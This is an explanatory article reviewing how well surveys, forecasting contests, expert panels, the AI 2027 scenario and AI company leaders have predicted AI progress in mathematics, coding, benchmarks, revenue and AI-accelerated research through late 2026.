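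He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, with a likely range of 7 to 15 because some cases were debatable. The researchers' probabilities added up to an expected total of about nine, so as a group they were close to right about the overall pace.

The researchers' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Levermore found that making every predicted wait one and a half times as long worsened the score to 0.27, and dividing every wait by one and a half worsened it to 0.26. When he shuffled the forecasts at random among the milestones, the score rose to 0.31, which suggests that the researchers had some idea of which milestones would come first.

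But 0.19 is not as impressive as it sounds. Someone who guessed that about three in ten milestones would happen, and gave every one of them a 30% chance, would have scored about 0.21 without knowing anything about the individual tasks. (Levermore's method was a little unfair to the researchers, because he mostly rounded their probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%.)

The researchers' errors also had a pattern. Text generation and coding had advanced faster than they expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly.

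Since then, the gap between progress in software and progress in robotics has widened. In 2023, researchers gave AI at least even odds of being able, by 2028, to build a payment website from scratch and to download and fine-tune a language model on its own. Coding agents now do both routinely. Researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in about 2045. Fortune (2026) reports that an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry in May 2026, and that by July AI had also solved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. That forecast was about 19 years too late. Researchers also expected a robot to be able to wire a new house by about 2040, and nobody has yet shown one that can.

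### The Millennium Prize forecast

The least accurate forecast so far concerns the hardest problems in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. People had solved only one by the time AI Impacts asked researchers when AI could solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" such as these.

In 2023 the answer was 27 years, or about 2050, the longest estimate for any of that year's 39 tasks. Todd reports that in December 2024 it was about 2054. Researchers had moved this date about four years later while moving human-level AI five years earlier. The four-year change may be mostly noise. More than 1,000 researchers took part in the later survey, but only about 150 of them answered this question if AI Impacts divided up the tasks as it had in 2023.

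On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether a smooth fluid flow always stays smooth. OpenAI's model proved that it doesn't, because under a smooth outside force the fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time. The Clay Institute's statement of the problem allows such a force, so the proof, which a computer has checked, settles the problem. Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catatrophe* (2026) reports that mathematicians working independently also claimed credit, but they had used advanced AI models too, so the forecast is wrong whoever gets the credit.

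Researchers had expected the solution to take about thirty years, but it came in 21 months. The error is slightly larger under the survey's definition, which counts a task as feasible up to a year before somebody does it.

We can't infer from the median alone what probability the researchers gave to a solution by September 2026. If they gave it 10%, they score 0.81 on that question, and if they gave it 5%, they score 0.90. Todd's own forecast, a 7% chance by the end of 2027, scores 0.86, and he calls it "woefully off".

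Bad luck is a poor explanation for this miss, because the forecast about publishable theorems was wrong in the same direction. Both forecasts failed because AI progressed faster in mathematics than researchers expected, so they amount to one large mistake about the whole subject.

Other forecasts were also too late, but by less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, such a problem by 2040. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median of 17 forecasters was December 2035, though that question also required a journal to publish the proof. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted it. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

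Todd had doubted that AI would move quickly from hard problems with known answers, like those in benchmarks, to new ideas, and many researchers probably did too. In December 2024, developers had only just begun to get much better answers by letting models compute for longer. Even in late August 2026, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* described the remaining Millennium problems as no more within reach of AI than of people. It reported that OpenAI's Astra model had failed to solve them, and that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown thought more computing power might change that. About two weeks later, OpenAI published its solution, which Live Science says took some 10,000 AI agents 88 hours to find.

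The researchers also seem to have ranked the tasks partly by how hard they are for people. They expected AI to wire a house ten years before it solved a Millennium problem, perhaps because electricians wire houses every day while the best mathematicians had failed at Navier–Stokes for generations. The founders of AI made a similar mistake about chess. Mathematics is easier for AI than its difficulty for people suggests, because a computer can check a proof and a system can try a huge number of ideas without breaking anything.

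### How far to trust the surveys

A survey is a much better guide to opinion in the field than a collection of public statements, which tend to come from people with striking views. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, told TIME that the "loudest five AI researchers on Twitter" give quite a different picture from her surveys. AI Impacts repeats almost the same questions each time, so its surveys can also show how opinion changes, which scattered quotations can't do reliably.

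These forecasts may not be reliable, because the respondents are experts in building AI, not in forecasting, and most have probably never had a forecast scored. If changing the wording of a question doubles the expected wait, many respondents can't have had a settled view before they read it. Averaging thousands of answers cancels out individual errors but not a mistake that most of the field shares, as the Millennium forecast shows. AI Impacts says readers should treat the numbers as rough estimates. It defends asking for them because governments have to act on some guess about the future, and the alternative is often an unstated guess.

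Sarma and colleagues think the direction of change is more reliable than any of the forecast dates, because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. That is sensible, but these methods are less independent than they look. The people behind them all saw the same products appear, so they could all have overreacted. The milestones that have come due since 2023 suggest that, at least for mathematics and software, they didn't react enough.

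Surveys this large also take a long time to publish. AI Impacts published the December 2024 results 21 months later, in the same month that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. More recent polls are smaller and use different definitions. According to Playtech, besides the 22% in the October 2026 Cybernews survey who said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Together, about two thirds thought that AGI already exists or will by 2031. But 52% of the researchers surveyed said that reaching AGI will take a fundamental breakthrough, so some of them must expect that breakthrough within five years.

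## Forecasting contests on AI benchmarks since 2021

Since 2021, several contests and panels have rewarded accurate AI forecasts or at least measured their accuracy. By contrast, AI Impacts' 2023 survey paid researchers $50 for responding, whether or not their forecasts came true. Forecasters in the contests and panels often predict what the best AI system will score on a particular benchmark by a particular date, so nobody has to decide afterwards what counts as human-level AI.

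### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The first benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics competitions. The second, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to professional level. The third tests whether a system can recognise what happens in short videos, and the fourth tests whether it can classify images altered to fool it. The table gives the forecasters' central estimates for June 2022 and the actual scores.

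| Benchmark | Forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were above the forecasters' 90% ranges, so the forecasters had given scores that high a chance of roughly 5% at most. They had not expected a score of 50% on MATH until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that was surprisingly fast, because the best system in 2021 scored 6.9%. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

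The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prizes came to about $20 per person for each question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety used software without that limit and gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50% in 2026.

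The miss looked worse because Google released the 50.3% result, from its Minerva model, on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high. Timing does not explain the miss at the next deadline. In 2021 the forecasters had expected 21% by June 2023, and the best score was 69.6%.

Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for 2023 in July 2022, after seeing Minerva's result. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) found that he had done well. The actual MATH score was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the actual MMLU score of 86.4% was at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus was slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month and could read his predictions, but the MMLU score was again far above their range.

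He had also published his reasons, so he could check those too. He had listed most of the improvements that raised the MATH score but had forgotten that developers would train larger models on more data. He acknowledges that two results make a short track record.

In 2022, Steinhardt believed that AI researchers were even worse at forecasting AI progress than the contest's forecasters. A year later, he thought experts looked better than generalists. He suspected that effort partly explained the difference, because in 2022 he had been thinking of hallway remarks, whereas the experts he assessed in 2023 had written down numbers and had some reason to get them right.

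### The 2022 persuasion tournament

Those experts had taken part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the design. For four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They first worked alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The institute offered rewards for accuracy and prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better. For questions about the distant future, it rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would answer.

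After four months of argument, the superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed about AI. One question was when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test with adversarial judges, as well as tests of general knowledge, programming and learning a video game. The superforecasters' median answer was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046. During the tournament, the spread of answers shrank by 38% among the superforecasters but grew by 35% among the AI experts, only nine of whom answered. Hadshar notes that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other subject.

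Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, its own review of the tournament's accuracy, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of those were about AI's scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading comprehension test) and whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

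| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' has 0.84, compared with 0.25 for a guess of 50%. The experts did better, but both groups had thought very unlikely an event that happened within three years.

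The experts may have been more accurate than the superforecasters on AI as much because they were optimistic about their field as because they knew it well. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and they were closer only where progress was fast. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

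Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, which suits such rules. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but there was no evidence that even the median beat the trend rule.

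A larger test is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts gave it 9%, although only five of the experts answered.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which makes new forecasts every month and is due to run until 2028. It began with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute found few differences between these expert groups, although it is often assumed that economists doubt AI and that its developers exaggerate. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20.

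The experts did disagree with the public about FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems. In 2025, 23% of the experts and 6% of the public thought that AI would get a nearly perfect score on it by the end of 2030. Todd, who joined the panel that August and was more optimistic than most of its members, predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026.

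Forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, went out of date almost at once. In late 2025 the median expert expected a top score of 14% on its hard section in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five where the experts had expected about two. A reader added that four earlier models had each solved one problem, but three different ones between them, so the field had advanced less than the top score suggests. The final result can only be higher, though, and Todd gives a top score of 53% for the end of 2025. Some forecasts were also much better than the median, since a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

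The groups' forecasts were closer together for METR's time horizon at 80% success. In the spring 2026 survey, the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. METR's measurement in May had already reached the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two. Todd had predicted about 6 hours, which still looked plausible in October.

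Participants in the same survey also forecast when AI would manage eight-hour tasks at that success rate. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. This time the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, perhaps because they had learned from their earlier misses.

Forecasters also underestimated how quickly customers would adopt and pay for AI. According to Todd, most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of the year may prove too high.

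Some forecasts of benchmark scores have been good. Epoch AI checked the predictions from a survey, conducted around the start of 2025, that asked what the best scores would be at the end of that year.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning research | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
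| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |

Two of these medians were almost exactly right and one was too high. The FrontierMath forecast is the most impressive, because the best score at the time was 2%, or 24% counting OpenAI's new o3 model. Months later, most LEAP panellists expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. The first group probably included more people who followed AI closely, and they were forecasting only one year ahead.

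### Small effects on output and jobs

Forecasters have done better on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he finds none. In March 2025 he wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while".

LEAP's experts expected some effect on jobs. Their median forecast was that white-collar employment would grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued. In another set of forecasts, published in March 2026, academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public all expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. Yet the median forecast in every group was for economic growth of only 2.5% a year, half a percentage point above the usual official forecast.

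People who expected rapid progress in AI could still predict a nearly normal economy, and that prediction has been right so far. This is a modest success, because a forecast of no large change comes true in most years. The forecasts for 2030 could still fail if companies take several years to reorganise their work around AI.

### Why the forecasts were too slow

Todd says he erred mainly because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and, early in 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts were often about halfway between what the old and new trends implied, but the faster trend continued.

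Suppose a system can complete tasks that take a person an hour. If that length doubles every eight months, it reaches 8 hours after two years. If it doubles every four months, it reaches 64 hours. A forecaster who can't tell which trend will continue might average the two and predict 36 hours, which will be badly wrong either way. A distribution with one peak near 8 hours and another near 64 would be a better forecast.

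Todd's second mistake was to think about scores in percentage points. Suppose the best score on a benchmark doubles from 2% to 4% in a year. On a logarithmic scale, the same progress would take a score of 10% to 20% in a year, but someone counting percentage points would expect it to reach only 12%.

Scores can't keep doubling, because they can't exceed 100%. A logistic scale deals with this by using the odds of a correct answer:

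odds = share of answers right ÷ share of answers wrong

When a score rises from 2% to 4%, the odds rise from 2/98 to 4/96, a factor of about 2.04. The same factor would raise a score of 10% to 18.5%, 50% to 67%, and 90% to only 95%. The table shows a score that starts at 2% and reaches 4% after a year, assuming either that it gains a constant number of points each year or that its odds grow by a constant factor.

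| Years | Two points a year | Constant growth in odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% |
| 3 | 8% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 26% |
| 5 | 12% | 42% |
| 8 | 18% | 86% |

In the first two years, the two forecasts are too close to tell easily which is right. By the fifth year, one is more than three times the other. A new, very hard benchmark usually starts near the bottom of this curve, where thinking in points leads to the largest errors later.

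This mistake doesn't explain the earlier miss on MATH. Steinhardt's forecasters expected scores of 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52% in successive years, so they expected the odds of a correct answer to roughly double each year. They predicted the right kind of curve, but the odds rose much faster, almost fourteenfold in the first ten months. One reason may be that few people had yet tried to do well on MATH. Scores on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication, so a forecaster who looked at other new benchmarks might have allowed for a jump.

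Nardo argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) that the people who best predicted AI's abilities mostly extended straight lines on logarithmic graphs and believed the result, even when it sounded like science fiction. They did worse at predicting politics and culture, where there is often no line to extend.

Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress, either. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, mentioned in a review on Open Philanthropy's website, found weak and inconclusive signs that people had expected too much progress. Anyone who now corrects for past underestimates is assuming that progress will keep outpacing expectations, but people can adjust their expectations too.

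### AI systems as forecasters

AI has also caught up with people at forecasting itself, at least as a team and on ordinary questions about the near future. In the latest comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) matched ten professional forecasters from Metaculus against a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, which was effectively a tie, since two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time by chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

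The best human forecasters may still have an edge over AI systems. Four of the ten professionals individually ranked above every AI system. This is a good result for the professionals, because with 274 systems and only ten people, luck should have put some of the systems at the top. Most of the systems are much weaker than the best ones, and a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points per question.

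ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test, shows the same rapid change. In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. On a podcast shortly before, the statistician Nate Silver had expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to catch up, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed. Cowen's forecast was closer, though even one year may have been slightly too long.

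Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, in September 2026. The leading systems build on the same language models as chatbots. Some combine models from several companies, which research different parts of a question and then debate the answer. Developers can also give a system only the information available at some past date, ask it about later events, and adjust it according to the results, while human forecasters can't practise this way on events whose outcomes they already know.

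Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with a company that makes AI forecasting systems, warns that such forecasting cups are more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons. It argues that the systems' main advantage is how much research they can do. For one question, a system read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's election board. The systems' judgement is weaker, and they are sometimes overconfident or make probability errors.

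AI systems also have trouble with conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Governments need this kind of forecast when they choose between policies. In a test about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that researchers think the systems have improved but are still behind the best superforecasters.

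ForecastBench takes its questions from prediction markets and from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts, according to Epoch AI. Good results on these questions are little evidence that a system can predict when human-level AI will arrive, and there are no past examples of that event yet to train it on.

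## AI 2027 and the forecasts of company leaders

Forecasters in the contests gave probabilities for separate benchmark scores, while the AI Futures Project, a small research group, wrote out a whole course of events. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes how AI might go from unreliable assistants to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander, the blogger who reviewed Cotra's model, wrote it with several colleagues. The leaders of AI companies have made briefer forecasts about the same period, and several of those have come due too.

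### What the scenario predicted

AI 2027 predicted that in mid-2025 companies would advertise AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, as personal assistants that could order a burrito, but few people would use them. Coding agents would do better, sometimes saving a programmer days of work, but they would be expensive and often bungle tasks. In late 2025 a fictional company called OpenBrain, three to nine months ahead of its rivals, would finish a model that was especially good at helping with AI research.

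In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading company is earning $55 billion a year and is worth $2.5 trillion by the end of 2026, and AI makes its software research 1.9 times as fast. By the end of 2027, AI has taken over all of the company's coding, then its research, and has reached superintelligence.

Todd points out that AI 2027 presented its authors' modal forecast, the course of events they thought most likely, and that their median was later. The difference can be large. Suppose superintelligence takes four steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking eighteen. A scenario that uses the most likely time for each step takes two years in total. But there is only a 13% chance that all four steps take six months, and the median total is four years.

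It would therefore be unfair to count AI 2027 as wrong just because 2027 ends without superintelligence. It would also be too easy for its authors to say afterwards that this was only the most likely date. Its predictions for 2025 and 2026 are a better test.

### The grades for 2025

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace, where 100% would mean exactly on schedule. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule, including the one about personal assistants that few people would use.

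| Quantity | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion a year | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, started at 72% and rose by less than a fifth as much as AI 2027 predicted.

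To get the 65%, the forecasters averaged the results within categories first, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. A plain average of all fifteen would have given 75%. They also had to decide how to handle an error in a graph they had published in 2025, which showed the time horizon of coding systems growing faster than their model implied. Actual progress was 66% as fast as the faulty graph predicted and 104% as fast as the corrected one predicted.

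The blog Second Thoughts raised the more serious objection that benchmark scores and data centres account for most of the 65%. The scenario depends on AI speeding up research, and on that measure the authors' own estimate was only 17% of what they had predicted. They had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so their new estimate for the end of that year was about the same as their original estimate for its start.

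Since then, revenue has far exceeded the scenario's figures. Todd reports that the scenario had the leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #190*, gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion. That is about $67 billion a year, already above the scenario's figure for the end of the year. But Todd says that by late 2026 events overall had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

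### How the authors' dates moved

The authors also publish the dates by which they expect several milestones. These dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. A superhuman coder is AI that does any coding task as well as a company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. An automated coder is AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. A superhuman AI researcher is AI good enough that a company would do better using only AI than using only the world's best human researchers.

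| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The authors together | Superhuman coder | About 2028 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All the update's authors | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 |

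*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave two main reasons for the change in April. New measurements suggested that the time horizon was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model had impressed him. Readers can check the first reason against METR's data, but the second is a judgement, and someone less impressed by the model would have kept the later date.

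The November change was larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, said a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was a METR report, published five days earlier, on how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. If METR was right, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in the original scenario.

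Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned a probability of under 4% to a speed-up that large by November. If METR's estimate is correct, that forecast gets a Brier score of at least 0.92 on the quantity the scenario is about.

These dates moved both later and earlier, as an honest forecaster's should when the news is mixed, whereas Good's only moved later. But moving two years later and then two years earlier within twenty months is a large swing, which suggests that each set of probabilities was too narrow. The November set could be too narrow as well. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that it was right to move the dates earlier but still gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a probability under 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting to evidence they should have accepted months before, when the companies were already describing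 it.

### Does AI speed up AI research?

The AI 2027 scenario depends on AI doing more and more of the work of improving AI. A randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 gave reason to doubt that AI helped at all, because experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools.

By 2026, people using AI tools were reporting large gains. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers said AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and made them three times as fast, though METR saw reasons to doubt such high answers. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic assumptions to estimate how much an eightfold increase in code would raise research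 output. In every model he tried, researchers' output more than doubled, though some of his colleagues disagree with him.

METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, is better evidence because METR spent about eleven weeks with the company's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and attributed most of the speedup to AI.

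Staff using the company's best internal model said they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. That could be roughly true even if progress only doubled in speed. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the other half twelve times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.85 times as fast. The staff may also be overestimating their gains.

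KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, and that Anthropic removed details that would have let outsiders check the estimate. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that coincided with the first reasoning models in 2024, when developers had a new training method and AI could do little research. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

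When AI has to do the research alone, the results are much worse. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test that gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents thought of some impressive directions but dropped them after tests on poor data. When criticised, they added caveats instead of trying something else, and they stopped with more than half their budget for AI use unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but the agents' logs show these failures independently of the reviewers' opinions.

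These results are consistent with METR's. At Anthropic, people choose what to try and AI does much of the work, while the experiment left the choice of approach to the AI. The speed-up at Anthropic also came from unreleased models, which are probably stronger than the ones in the experiment. By the end of 2026, the scenario required only AI that can do much of the work under human direction, and METR's report suggests that Anthropic has it. For 2027, the scenario also requires AI that is good at choosing what to try, and nobody outside the companies has shown that AI can do this.

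AI also seems less capable at ordinary work than the scenario predicts. At the scenario's pace, coding systems would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that benchmark tasks are unusually tidy and that the gap between forecasts and real work is growing. He is right that performance on real work is below the forecasts, but OpenAI's figure was 23% in March, so its agents' success rate on messy work doubled in seven months.

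### Amodei and 90% of the code

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known recent forecast by a company leader: "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code," as quoted in the blogger jessicata's yearly review of AI predictions. The latest deadline was September 2025. He also said that AI would be writing all code for software engineers within a year, according to *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025).

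In August 2025, shortly before the first deadline, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers, who said they could fully hand over at most 20% of their tasks, mainly tedious ones. This doesn't show whether the forecast was right, because an engineer can let AI write nearly all the code while still making decisions, checking the work and correcting it. But jessicata thought that AI was probably writing less than 90% of the code actually used even at big technology companies, and marked the forecast false "in the relevant sense".

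In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, said that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, as Observer (2026) reports. Cherny was talking about his own product, but the eightfold rise in merged code supports his claim, since people could hardly have typed that much. At Anthropic, Amodei's 90% forecast seems to have come true within about ten months instead of six. Amodei's bolder forecast, that AI would write all code within a year, still came true there on time, or very nearly.

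By September 2026, a year after the first deadline, AI was doing more than typing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 working days of effort from agents for every eight hours they worked themselves.

Graders still disagree because Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to measure it. One of jessicata's commenters thought he meant lines of code, the natural measure of quantity. Jessicata objected that a simple script can produce endless useless lines. The commenter then suggested "economically useful code", because Amodei was talking about jobs. The commenter also doubted that judging the forecast by Anthropic alone would be generous to Amodei. Anthropic's staff have every reason to use their own product, but companies doing routine programming might let AI write a larger share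 of their code. The forecast was late at Anthropic, and nobody has a count that could settle it for the whole world.

Amodei made a stronger claim at Davos in January 2026, that AI was six to twelve months from handling most software engineering from start to finish. The six-month mark has passed, and the twelve-month mark is in January 2027. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

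In 2025 Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work alone for days or weeks, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for naming a date, but called the forecast unlikely to come true and said it would have been better with checkpoints along the way. AI has reached Anthropic's standard in parts of mathematics but not in open-ended AI research, though the evidence on AI research comes from only two papers.

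### Altman, Musk and Hassabis

Elon Musk, who runs an AI company as well as Tesla, said in 2024 that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." Jessicata judged this mostly false for 2025 but hard to grade, because AI was already better than people at some things and much worse at others. Musk then said that superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", might come in 2025 and, if not, would come in 2026 "for sure". Less than a month of 2026 remains, and this forecast will probably prove wrong, as his confident forecasts about driverless cars did.

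Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reportedly told Donald Trump that the industry would deliver AGI during Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In 2025 OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, which proved much too cautious. In September 2026 OpenAI published its own system's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and by October, Todd says, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

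In autumn 2025 OpenAI also set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. This system could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled person several days. OpenAI announced that it had met the goal in September 2026, but this was its own assessment, and a generous one. In October its agents completed an estimated 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so an intern of this kind fails at most day-long jobs. Still, the system exists, and OpenAI named the right month. Its next goal is a full AI researcher by March 2028.

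Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has been more careful, and none of his main forecasts has come due yet. In early 2025 he said AGI was "probably a handful of years away". Later that year he said that AI able to invent its own important scientific hypotheses, as Einstein did with relativity, was three to five years away, so the earliest of his dates is 2028.

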